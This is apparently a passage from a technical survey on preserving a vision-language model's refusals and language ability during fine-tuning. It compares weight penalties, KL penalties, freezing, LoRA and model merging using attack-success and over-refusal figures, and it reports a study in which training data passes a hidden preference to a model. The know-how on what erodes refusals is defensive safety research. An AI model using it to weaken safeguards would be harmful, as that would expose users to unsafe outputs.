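Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, recommended L2-SP as the standard penalty for fine-tuning image classifiers. "SP" stands for "starting point". Applied to a VLM, the loss is

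L = CE(image answers) + (λ/2) Σᵢ ( wᵢ − wᵢ⁰ )²,

where wᵢ is a weight in the language model and wᵢ⁰ is its value in the original chat model. The sum leaves out the connector, which has no counterpart in the chat model. Li and colleagues use ordinary weight decay for such new parts, which pulls weights toward zero. Weight decay on the language model itself would not anchor it, because the chat model's weights aren't zero. LoRA is an exception. Its trained addition starts at zero, so weight decay on the two small matrices pulls the model back toward the original.

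L2-SP takes little computation because the trainer stores the original weights but never runs the original model. In Li and colleagues' largest classifier, it added less than 1% to the computation in each training step.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) multiplies each squared change by an importance Fᵢ:

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ ( wᵢ − wᵢ⁰ )².

The importances are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small weight changes affect a model's probabilities. To estimate them for a language model, the trainer runs the original model on a set of prompts and samples tokens from its probabilities. The trainer then computes the gradient of each token's log-probability with respect to every weight, squares these gradients and averages them. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) follows the common practice of using the answers in the dataset instead of sampled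 tokens, which takes less computation but is less exact.

EWC therefore needs prompts, but only once, before training. Running the model on harmful requests would identify the weights that matter for refusals, and running it on ordinary text would identify the weights that matter for language ability.

Both penalties worked well on image classifiers. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a scene classifier on indoor scenes, its accuracy on the original task fell by 24.1 points with ordinary weight decay, 5.3 with L2-SP and 4.9 with EWC. In all four comparisons, EWC's advantage over L2-SP was 0.6 points or less. These tests did not measure safety or language ability.

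### From weights to outputs

The Fisher matrix F links a change in weights to a change in outputs. Let Δ be the vector of weight changes. The forward KL is the average, over tokens drawn from the original model, of

log original(y) − log new(y).

Expanding this average in powers of Δ gives three terms:

- The constant term is zero, because the models are identical when Δ = 0.
- The linear term is zero, because the original model's probabilities always sum to 1, which makes the average gradient of its log-probabilities zero.
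- The quadratic term is ½ΔᵀFΔ.

For small changes, KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the change in the weights and F is the Fisher information matrix. EWC keeps only the diagonal of F, and L2-SP treats every weight as equally important. Reverse KL has the same quadratic term, so the direction of a KL penalty matters little while the models are close.

Suppose a model has two weights and its Fisher matrix is F = diag(10, 0.1). L2-SP gives the same penalty for moving either weight by 0.1. But moving the first weight produces a KL of ½ · 10 · 0.01 = 0.05, while moving the second produces only 0.0005. EWC weights the penalty by F, so it penalizes the first move 100 times as much as the second.

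EWC can still misestimate the KL when weights interact. Suppose two weights each have importance 1, but the off-diagonal entries of F are −0.9. Raising both weights by 0.1 produces a KL of only 0.001, because the effects nearly cancel. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 produces a KL of 0.019. EWC estimates 0.01 in both cases because it ignores the off-diagonal entries.

The approximation also fails for large changes. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) found that the increase in a language model's loss grew as the size of the weight change to the power 2.43, rather than the power 2 that the approximation predicts, so doubling the change multiplies the increase by about 5.4 instead of 4.

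EWC's quadratic approximation to the KL is particularly poor for firm refusals. Suppose the first token can either start a refusal or not, and the chat model gives the refusal a probability of 0.999. If training lowers the refusal's logit by 10, its probability falls to 0.04. The true KL is 3.1, but the quadratic formula gives 0.05 because it extrapolates from small changes, which barely affect a probability so close to 1. EWC may therefore give low importance to the weights behind a model's firmest refusals. A KL penalty on harmful prompts avoids this problem because it uses the actual probabilities at every training step.

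### How penalties, merging and freezing relate

A simple model of training shows what L2-SP has in common with merging and freezing. Suppose the task loss for one weight is ½h(w − w*)², where w* is the best value for the task and h is the curvature, which measures how quickly the loss rises away from w*. Adding the penalty ½λ(w − w⁰)² and setting the derivative to zero gives

h(w − w*) + λ(w − w⁰) = 0,

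so

w = w⁰ + ( h / (h + λ) ) · ( w* − w⁰ ).

The weight moves a fraction h/(h + λ) of the way from its original value to the task optimum. Li and colleagues derive the same result for many weights at once. The table compares a weight that matters a lot for the task (h = 4) with one that matters little (h = 0.25). For EWC, their importances to the original model are 10 and 0.1, respectively.

| Method | Movement, h = 4 | Movement, h = 0.25 |
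|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning (λ = 0) | 100% | 100% |
| L2-SP, λ = 1 | 80% | 20% |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 29% | 71% |
| Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights | 50% | 50% |
| Freezing (infinite λ) | 0% | 0% |

With L2-SP, a weight can move if the new task requires it, even if the original model's behavior depends on that weight. EWC restricts changes to the weights that matter most to that behavior and lets the others move more freely. Plain averaging doesn't factor in either the new task's requirements or a weight's importance to the original model.

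Averaging is therefore a less efficient way to stay close. If both weights start equally far from their task optima, L2-SP with λ = 1.75 ends at the same total distance from the start as averaging, but with about half as much task loss remaining. However, a developer can try many merging ratios after one training run, while every new λ requires another.

A weight penalty can also be combined with merging. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Incremental Moment Matching* (2017) trains with a weak L2-SP penalty before merging, to make the loss vary smoothly between the two models.

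Real networks are not quadratic, and training usually stops before reaching an optimum, so these percentages are only a guide.

### Size and direction of a change

Colasurdo and colleagues directly tested whether changing a multimodal model's weights less preserves more of its abilities. In single runs on the anime style, they trained Janus-Pro with five objectives and measured the size of each weight change relative to the original weights. The results cover language and visual ability, not safety.

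| Objective | Weight change | Distance from anime style | Perplexity on English | MMLU | Image understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | about 0.24 | 13.71 | 49.2 | 1785 |
| No penalty | 1.55% | 0.155 | 13.67 | 49.5 | 1783 |
| L2-SP | 0.60% | 0.139 | 14.05 | 48.5 | 1781 |
| Squared difference in logits | 1.14% | 0.216 | 13.70 | 49.6 | 1798 |
| KL | 1.57% | 0.108 | 13.78 | 49.7 | 1796 |
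| Image reconstruction, no reference model | 1.56% | 0.148 | 13.74 | 49.8 | 1767 |

L2-SP cut the weight change by more than half, but no objective preserved the untrained abilities measurably better than the others. Training without a penalty did no measurable damage to them, so the experiment can't show whether L2-SP helps when ordinary training does cause forgetting.

In Colasurdo and colleagues' experiments, the size of a weight change alone was a poor guide to its effect. The model trained with a KL penalty moved as far in weight space as the one trained without a penalty, but learned the style much better. The L2-SP model moved least, but its English perplexity rose most. They conclude that the direction of a change is probably what threatens other abilities.

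Their chained runs support this more strongly. After Welsh and then anime training, the weights were 2.76% from the base model and English perplexity was 229.8. Training on medical text next moved the weights further from the base model, to 3.33%, but improved English perplexity to 12.14.

The team ran each objective once, so the comparison is weak evidence for small differences between objectives. The reported standard errors reflect only the choice of test examples, not variation between training runs. Even by that measure, the rise in perplexity with L2-SP was about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance.

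*MixSD* (2026) tested the same idea on text models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using about 40 checkpoints of each size. The squared size of the weight change correlated only weakly with the loss of general ability, at 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10. A measure of the change's direction had much stronger correlations, at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57. This measure divides the average Fisher importance along the change by the average over all directions. With F = diag(10, 0.1), for example, it is about 2 for a change in the first weight and 0.02 for a change in the second. The paper estimated the Fisher matrix on examples from the same benchmarks it used to measure forgetting, which probably improved the direction measure's predictions. A developer usually would not know in advance which abilities training will damage.

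Measuring changes in outputs doesn't perfectly predict forgetting either. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), a larger KL on the training data went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each correlation used only six results.

Holding the weights closer to their starting values can make an unwanted change stronger. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) told a text model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on the numbers alone. The copy named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning, but 87% of the time after training with rank-1 LoRA. The rank is the width of LoRA's two thin matrices, and a lower rank restricts the change more. An L2 penalty on a high-rank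 adapter also strengthened the preference.

The proposed explanation is that these constraints favor simple solutions, and learning a preference for cats may be a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorizing them. The experiments measured hidden preferences, not refusals, but they show that a more constrained update doesn't always have fewer side effects.

### LoRA rank and harmful images

Gulati and Raval found the opposite pattern when they varied LoRA rank in a VLM. They trained Gemma3-4B on 1,500 examples from a harmful dataset of face pictures paired with racist answers, using ranks from 8 to 256. A judge model then scored the model's answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and they kept the worst of three answers to each question.

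On questions with images, the score rose from 39.1 at rank 8 to 71.4 at rank 256. On text-only questions, it was 1.2 at rank 8 and 41.2 at rank 128.

A low rank may have helped only because the model learned less from the harmful data. Gulati and Raval used the same learning rate for every rank, while Feng and colleagues found that lower ranks need higher learning rates and tuned the rate separately for each rank. A fair test would compare models trained at different ranks once they had learned the training task equally well.

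Gulati and Raval also report identical scores and margins of error for the rank-8 model and a model trained on only 10% harmful data. They don't explain the match, so one of the two results may be a mistake.

A higher rank usually allows a larger weight change. In Colasurdo and colleagues' image runs, the change grew from 0.58% at rank 2 to 1.91% at rank 64, with no measurable loss of untrained abilities. The content of the training data seems to matter more than the size of the weight change.

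### Weight constraints for refusals

The direct tests of how weight constraints affect refusals are text-only. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on harmless data, with and without EWC.

| Harmless training data | ASR, ordinary | ASR, EWC | Task score, ordinary | Task score, EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
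| GSM8K (mathematics) | 66.0 | 44.8 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| SST2 (sentiment) | 6.2 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 92.2 |
| Code | 46.4 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 8.5 |

EWC made the model safer on every task, but it left most of the damage from mathematics training and prevented much of the learning on code. Penalizing outputs by matching the safe model's logits on a few hundred stored safety examples did far better, keeping ASR below 1% on all three tasks with a code score of 18.9. The table gives one EWC result for each task, so a different λ might have balanced safety and learning better.

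Newer methods try to find the directions that matter for refusals instead of judging each weight separately. In the earlier example with interacting weights, F becomes diagonal if the trainer measures changes in the sum and the difference of the two weights. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, use a related change of coordinates in their method, WSR-Tune:

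1. Run the safe model on harmful prompts with refusals, and record the activations entering each layer.
2. Find the main directions in which those activations vary, and rewrite the layer's weights in terms of them.
3. Measure how sensitive the loss on refusals is to each rewritten weight.
4. Freeze the most sensitive 10% and train the rest on the new task.

After ordinary fine-tuning, a safety-trained Llama-2-7B had an average attack success rate of 53.8% across plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Freezing 10% of the original weights lowered the rate to 34.0%, and freezing half lowered it to 18.4%. WSR-Tune lowered it to 14.7% with only 10% frozen.

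The change of coordinates may contribute less than those figures suggest. In an ablation on Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing the most sensitive weights in the original coordinates lowered ASR from 20.8% to 9.2%, and mathematics accuracy was 40.4%. With the new coordinates, ASR was 6.9% and accuracy was 39.0%. Two other methods had a lower ASR, between 5% and 6%, but their accuracy fell below 20%, compared with 41.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

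WSR-Tune chooses its directions once, before training, so they could become outdated as the weights change. For text models trained on several subjects in turn, *SafeAnchor* (2026) addresses this by using the Fisher matrix to find the important directions among the LoRA weights and updating those directions after each subject. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that constraining weights alone is not enough, and also constrains internal activations.

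*Act on What You See* (2026) applies EWC to a multimodal robot model that takes in images and instructions and outputs movements. The robot first learns to move considerately around people, then learns to slow down or stop before a collision. EWC protects the earlier behavior, using parameter importances computed on scenes without danger.

A developer could do something similar for a VLM by computing the importances on the original chat model's refusals before vision-language training. But EWC did much worse than matching outputs in Alssum and colleagues' tests, so a KL penalty on harmful text prompts is the better starting point.

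## Safety kept and capability lost: penalties and distillation against freezing and merging

Penalties and distillation limit how much vision-language training changes the language model. A developer can instead freeze the language model, or train it freely and then merge it with another model. Freezing most reliably preserves safety on text requests, and merging is the quickest method to try on a finished VLM. Both can reduce visual ability, and freezing doesn't ensure that the model refuses when the harmful content is in an image.

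### What freezing guarantees

If the language model keeps all its original weights, as in stage 1 of the LLaVA recipe, it gives the same answers to text-only prompts as the original chat model, so refusals, over-refusals and language ability can't change. This assumes that the prompt format is the same, including the system prompt and the markers around the user's turn, since changing these can change how often a model refuses. It also assumes that the conversation contains no images, because an image's vectors stay in the sequence and can affect the answers to later questions, even unrelated ones.

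Safety can still fail on requests with images, because the connector changes. Training passes the loss back through the frozen language model to the connector, which learns to produce whatever vectors make the dataset's answers more likely. Those vectors can change how the model answers as well as represent what is in the picture.

In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained connectors of about 50 million parameters for several frozen text-only models, the largest being GLM-5.2 with 743 billion parameters. These models can reason before they answer, but the training answers left the space for reasoning empty, and the connectors learned to suppress the reasoning. The team restored it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems drawn as pictures, with a quarter of the reward given for non-empty reasoning. The language models' weights stayed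 unchanged throughout. Ordinary image datasets contain very few refusals, so a connector might learn to suppress refusals in the same way, but the team did not test safety.

The one rough measurement of image safety with a frozen language model comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested InstructBLIP and two other VLMs on harmful pictures. *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* lists InstructBLIP among the VLMs that keep the language model frozen. In the gun category, InstructBLIP answered safely about as often as its original chat model when given captions, but hardly ever when given the pictures.

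A frozen language model's refusals can carry over to another medium, though, as they did to speech in DeSTA2.5-Audio. This may be partly because its connector was trained on answers written by the language model itself.

### The visual cost of frozen weights

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the largest effort to add vision without changing the language model. Meta inserted a new layer after every fourth layer of Llama 3 to let the text tokens draw information from the image. It trained these layers and the image encoder on about 6 billion image-text pairs and kept the pretrained language model frozen. Meta then replaced that language model with the instruction-tuned version and continued training, again without changing the language weights. Meta says it chose this design partly because it leaves text-only performance unchanged.

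The visual scores were competitive for 2024. The 405-billion-parameter model scored 92.6 on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, compared with 92.8 for GPT-4o. On MMMU, a set of college-level problems with images, it scored 64.5, between GPT-4V (56.4) and GPT-4o (69.1). But the new layers added about 100 billion parameters, which few developers could afford to train or run. Meta did not train a matching model with unfrozen language weights, so the scores don't show how much freezing reduced visual ability. Neither test measures refusals.

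A small connector takes much less compute to train, but its results are less consistent. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 with and without the pictures to see how much the connector contributed.

| GLM-5.2, accuracy (%) | Without pictures | With pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 63.6 | 71.4 |
| MMMU-Pro, a harder version | 42.3 | 56.8 |
| BLINK, questions about one image | 41.7 | 50.9 |
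| BLINK, questions about several images | 37.8 | 39.6 |

Comparing frozen VLMs by their MMMU scores can be misleading, because most of the score in the first row comes from a language model that hasn't seen the pictures. The clearest weakness is in the last row, where the model failed to give a readable answer to 44.5% of the questions about several images, compared with 1.7% of the same questions without the images.

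Frozen weights may not be the main cause, since the training data had only one image per conversation. Further training the connector on 1,000 examples of matching points between pictures raised accuracy on the corresponding BLINK task from 26.2% to 56.4%, with the language model still frozen. A developer who freezes the language model should therefore train the connector on every kind of visual task the VLM needs before concluding that its weights have to change.

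Alibaba's Qwen team made the opposite choice. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the team trained only the connector on the first 67 billion tokens, then trained every weight on about 2 trillion more. To protect language ability, it mixed text-only data into these later stages. About a third of the 1.2 million examples for supervised fine-tuning were also text-only. The team reports that its largest model beats its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks.

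The Qwen team also distilled the smaller Qwen3-VL models on text-only data, first training them on answers written by stronger teachers and then using on-policy distillation with a KL loss. The aim was to improve reasoning, not to keep them close to an original chat model. After the vision training, the team also trained its models on human preferences. A developer that can run its own preference training has less need to preserve an earlier model's refusals than one that starts from someone else's chat model.

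### Freezing some layers, or adding LoRA

Freezing only part of the language model is a compromise. Lee and colleagues, who ran the before-and-after safety tests of Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna, froze different blocks of layers in Llama-2-Chat during vision-language training. Earlier research had linked layers 6 to 14 to refusals.

| Frozen layers | Visual accuracy (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | ASR, text (%) | ASR, images (%) |
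|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 25.1 | 58.6 | 97.3 |
| 0–5 | 65.1 | 21.3 | 65.3 | 98.4 |
| 6–14 | 65.2 | 27.4 | 41.3 | 91.5 |
| 15–31 | 48.3 | 26.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |

Only freezing layers 6 to 14 helped, and it did not reduce visual accuracy. The first row is doubtful, however, because its three safety figures differ from those the paper gives elsewhere for the same model (54.4, 96.2 and 19.6) and almost match those for the Vicuna VLM. The row may combine two models. From the 54.4% baseline given elsewhere, freezing these layers lowered text ASR by 13 points, compared with 11 points for the Vicuna VLM (from 58.7% to 47.6%). Freezing prevented about 30% of the loss of text safety in the Llama-based VLM and 24% in the Vicuna-based one, but did little for image safety in either.

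LoRA keeps more language ability than full fine-tuning but learns less about images. In WINGS, Zhang and colleagues trained VLMs from Qwen1.5 with both methods on the same data. The original language model scored 60.9 on MMLU, the fully fine-tuned model 50.8 and the LoRA model 59.7. On the visual benchmark MMBench, the fully fine-tuned model scored 66.1 and the LoRA model 62.8. They did not test safety, but Zong and colleagues' LLaVA experiments show that LoRA can lose more safety than full fine-tuning when the data contains a few harmful examples.

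LoRA has another advantage if the developer keeps the adapter separate after training. The software can switch the adapter off in conversations without images, so the original chat model answers with all its refusals intact. After full fine-tuning, the same arrangement requires two complete models. Zhang and colleagues object that this takes more memory and makes worse use of stored computation in long conversations that mix text and images. A LoRA adapter solves the memory problem, but the software would still have to process the earlier turns again when the first image arrives. After that, the conversation also has no more protection than it would with any other VLM.

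### Safety tuning followed by merging

Lee and colleagues also tried to make their VLMs safer with VLGuard, the set of harmful and harmless images with suitable answers. They either mixed its training set into the LLaVA data (multitask tuning) or trained the VLM on the LLaVA data first and then on VLGuard (sequential tuning).

For merging, they combined the sequentially tuned VLM with a second copy of the original VLM, which they had trained further on ordinary conversations about images. The merged weights were

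0.4 · safety-tuned + 0.6 · conversation-tuned.

| VLM | ASR, text (%) | ASR, images (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Visual accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, no safety tuning | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| … multitask | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| … sequential | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |
| … merged | 0.3 | 0.7 | Not reported | 61.6 |
| Vicuna, no safety tuning | 58.7 | 97.3 | 25.3 | 61.1 |
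| … multitask | 51.1 | 8.0 | 27.8 | 60.9 |
| … sequential | 1.0 | 1.1 | 92.8 | 39.9 |
| … merged | 0.8 | 1.1 | 31.1 | 49.4 |

Multitask tuning fixed most of the image safety problem with almost no loss of visual capability, but left text ASR high. The Llama-based VLM also still had an image safety gap, with an ASR of 39.5% on the unsafe combinations in SIUO.

Sequential tuning nearly eliminated unsafe answers, mostly by making the models refuse more prompts of every kind. On the earlier rough measure of how well a model tells harmful prompts from harmless ones, the Llama-based VLM scores 26 on text before and after sequential tuning, while the Vicuna-based VLM drops from 16 to 6. After merging, the Vicuna-based VLM scores 68, slightly above the original Vicuna's 61. This is the most encouraging result for merging, because no other merged model has a published over-refusal score.

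After sequential tuning, the Llama-based VLM's average accuracy on three visual benchmarks was about 42% (42.6 in the paper's text, 42.3 in its table and 42.1 when calculated from the individual scores). Most of the drop came from MME, where accuracy fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. Accuracy fell less on MMBench, from 65.3% to 60.1%, and on SEEDBench, from 67.1% to 64.3%. MME's questions have two possible answers, so guessing should score about 50%. A score of 2% suggests that the model refused to answer or wrote answers in a form the scoring didn't recognize. Its real loss of visual ability was probably closer to the 3 to 5 points it lost on the other two tests.

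Merging lowered visual accuracy by 2.7 points for the Llama-based VLM and 11.7 points for the Vicuna-based VLM. The larger drop might also come from answer format, but Lee and colleagues give only the average. Two more elaborate merging methods, TIES and DARE, did about as well as simple averaging on the Llama-based VLM.

The merged models' safety scores may be somewhat too high, because the team chose the 4:6 ratio by its results on the same benchmarks. More importantly for anchoring, neither model that went into the merge was the original chat model. The safety came from VLGuard's examples with images, and merging preserved it while removing much of the over-refusal. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether averaging a VLM with its original chat model would restore the lost refusals.

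Lee and colleagues also applied DPO to a VLM built from Tulu-2. Training on text-only safety preferences lowered text ASR from 64.7% to 40.9%, but ASR with images fell only from 95.4% to 90.8%, which suggests that other text-only methods may also leave a VLM vulnerable to attacks with images. Training on preferences that included images lowered text ASR to 19.5% and ASR with images to 14.0%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 14.4% to 42.0%.

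### Merging with a text model

Two studies from 2025 merged a multimodal model with a text-only one. Both measured language ability, and neither measured safety.

*Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization* (Pikabea, Lacunza and colleagues, 2025) describes a LLaVA-style VLM built from Salamandra-7B, a chat model trained on 35 European languages. After training on English image data, the VLM mostly answered in English. When asked in German for a caption, it replied in German only 2.7% of the time. The team first added about 315,000 multilingual text-only examples to the training data, then interpolated between the resulting language weights and the original ones.

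| Model | Captions in German (%) | Captions in Russian (%) | AI2D (diagrams) | MMStar | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image data only | 2.7 | 3.8 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 57.0 |
| With text-only data | 88.7 | 52.9 | 75.4 | 48.9 | 54.3 |
| With text-only data, then merged | 94.1 | 92.4 | 57.2 | 42.3 | 52.0 |

Merging restored the right language more reliably, but accuracy on diagrams fell by 18 points. Caption quality also fell in every language with a published score. Other merging ratios and a different interpolation method led to the same trade-off. Adding text-only data achieved most of the benefit with a much smaller loss of visual ability, so it seems the better first step for a developer who can still change the training run.

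The text-only data had to cover each language. When the team left German out, the VLM answered in German 5.4% of the time, barely more than without any text-only data. Unlike the reference model in Colasurdo and colleagues' Welsh experiment, Salamandra had known the language well beforehand.

Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil (2025), in *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models*, used six-layer models trained on at most 100 million words of text. They trained a text-only model and a multimodal model from the same random starting weights, rather than building the multimodal model from the text model. The multimodal model's grammar scores declined late in training, and giving the text model a weight of 0.3 in the merge helped maintain them.

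They found no significant loss of visual ability, but their test could hardly have shown one. They used Winoground, in which a model must match pictures with captions that contain the same words in a different order. Earlier models of this kind scored between 51.6% and 56.2%, and guessing gives 50%. Pikabea and colleagues' result is much more relevant to a VLM people would use.

Merging several versions of a vision adapter can also improve visual ability without changing the language model. Meta averaged the weights of its best Llama 3 vision adapters from runs with different settings, and the averaged adapter consistently outperformed the one from the best single run.

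### LoRA, rehearsal and softened targets

*Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* compared several low-compute remedies on the LLaVA recipe. One of them, which the paper calls soft targets, is also known as label smoothing. It lowers the target for the correct token from 1 to 1 − α and divides α equally among all the other tokens. Like distillation, it trains on probabilities instead of a single correct token, but it has no teacher. If the correct answer is "red", soft targets give "crimson" the same tiny probability as "carrot", whereas a teacher would give "crimson" more.

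The main comparison used Pythia-160M, a very small base model. The visual score is a harmonic mean over several tests, so a low score on any one test keeps it low.

| Training | Language accuracy | Visual score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8 | 5.3 |
| LoRA | 30.9 | 2.4 |
| LoRA with soft targets | 29.9 | 3.4 |
| Soft targets | 29.8 | 10.6 |

The paper's text says that soft targets caused the least forgetting, but its figures show that LoRA caused less. Soft targets did do better than LoRA on the three text-generation datasets mentioned earlier. Their advantage here is that they limited forgetting while doubling the visual score.

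That advantage disappeared when a 410-million-parameter model learned the visual tasks one after another. After the second visual stage, the model trained with soft targets alone had a visual score of 0.2, compared with 44.2 for ordinary fine-tuning, and had lost slightly more language ability. LoRA scored 37.5 and lost much less language ability. The best combination at the end of the sequence was LoRA, soft targets and rehearsal, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into training. It lost 2.8 points of language accuracy, compared with 7.7 for ordinary fine-tuning.

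The rehearsal examples came from the earlier multimodal stages, not from the language model's original training data, so this experiment doesn't test the text-only data that the Qwen team and Pikabea and colleagues used. It also doesn't measure refusals. Forgetting was much smaller in chat-tuned models. The same LLaVA training lowered language accuracy by 2.2 points in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia base model and raised it by 1.2 points in the instruction-tuned version.

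### The methods side by side

No published experiment seems to compare a KL penalty or distillation with freezing or merging on the safety of the same VLM. The nearest comparison, by Alssum and colleagues, covers only text models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B on new tasks and tested EWC (discussed under weight penalties), distillation, several ways of reusing stored examples, and a merging method called MagMax. DER, a logit-matching method that did far better than EWC, gave the best balance of safety and task performance. For text models, this favors an output penalty on harmful prompts over merging. But a VLM also has to learn to use images, and these results don't show how much the penalty would limit that learning or whether it would keep the model safe on image inputs.

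The next table collects the measurements made on multimodal models. The rows come from different models and tests, so the table doesn't rank the methods. Each arrow points from the score without the method to the score with it.

| Method | ASR, text (%) | ASR, images (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Visual ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on text prompts | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | No loss in learning a drawing style |
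| Distillation on dataset answers (LinguDistill) | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Worse at reading text in images |
| Training on the VLM's own best answers | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 67.4 → 67.6 (MMBench) |
| On-policy distillation from SafeLM, with VLGuard | Not measured | 48.0 → 0.0 | Not measured | About 1 point lost |
| L2-SP | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | No measurable loss |
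| Freezing the whole language model | Same as original | No ASR; 0.8% safe answers on gun pictures | Text: same as original. Images: not measured | Not measured against an unfrozen copy |
| Freezing layers 6–14 (Vicuna) | 58.7 → 47.6 | 97.3 → 93.7 | 25.3 → 29.6 | 61.1 → 60.0 |
| Merging with the original chat model | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 75.4 → 57.2 (AI2D) |
| Merging two VLMs (Llama-2-Chat) | 54.4 → 0.3 | 96.2 → 0.7 | Not measured | 64.3 → 61.6 |
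| Merging two VLMs (Vicuna) | 58.7 → 0.8 | 97.3 → 1.1 | 25.3 → 31.1 | 61.1 → 49.4 |

The methods with the best safety scores all trained on harmful images with safe answers. Shang and colleagues used VLGuard alongside their text-only teacher, and the merged VLMs inherited their safety from VLGuard. The methods in the first three rows and L2-SP have no safety scores because their developers were studying language or visual ability.

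The methods' computing requirements are easier to compare because they mostly follow from how each method works, although no one seems to have timed the methods side by side.

| Method | Extra training | Extra cost per answer | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Running the new model and the reference on the anchoring texts | None | The original model or its stored outputs, and anchoring texts |
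| Self-written answers | Writing every answer once | None | The original model, and captions or reference answers |
| On-policy distillation | Writing new answers throughout training | None | A teacher, preferably with the same tokenizer |
| L2-SP or EWC | Very little for L2-SP; gradients on a set of prompts for EWC | None | The original weights, and prompts for EWC |
| Freezing | None, and fewer weights to update | None with a LLaVA-style connector; high with Llama 3's added layers | The original weights |
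| Merging with the original | None | None | A finished VLM and the original weights |
| Merging two VLMs | Two more rounds of fine-tuning | None | A finished VLM, safety examples with images, and ordinary conversations |

For a 7-billion-parameter model, Lee and colleagues report that vision-language training took about six hours on four H100 GPUs, safety tuning about one hour, and DPO about eighteen.

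### Choosing by constraint

If answers to text requests must not change at all, the developer should freeze the language model or use a LoRA adapter that the software switches off when there is no image, because a KL penalty can only make changes smaller. Freezing also suits a developer who can't retest text safety after every training run, though the developer still needs to run tests with images.

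If the VLM needs visual skills that a connector can't provide, the language model has to be trained. The most sensible starting point is a KL penalty on harmful, borderline and ordinary text prompts, with text-only data mixed into the training. The evidence for the penalty's effect on refusals comes from text models, so the developer should treat it as promising and compare it with text-only data alone. If there isn't enough memory to keep a second model loaded, storing the reference model's outputs in advance is better than switching to a weight penalty.

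A developer with a finished VLM and no training budget can merge it with its original chat model at several ratios in an afternoon. The developer should start with a small weight on the original and include diagrams and documents in the visual tests, since an average over easy benchmarks could hide a loss like the one on AI2D. If there is some budget for training, safety tuning on images followed by merging has the strongest published safety results. This method also works when the original chat model is unavailable, because it merges two versions of the VLM.

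Adding L2-SP or a KL penalty on text prompts to a fully frozen language model does nothing, because both penalties are always zero. Only methods that train the connector are worth adding, such as self-written answers, ReGap's penalty on the distance between image and text vectors, or distillation on requests drawn as pictures. When the language model is trained, a KL penalty can cover text requests while safety examples with images cover image requests. Merging can follow any of these methods. It should do less damage to a model that an earlier penalty has kept close to the original, though no one appears to have tested this on a VLM.
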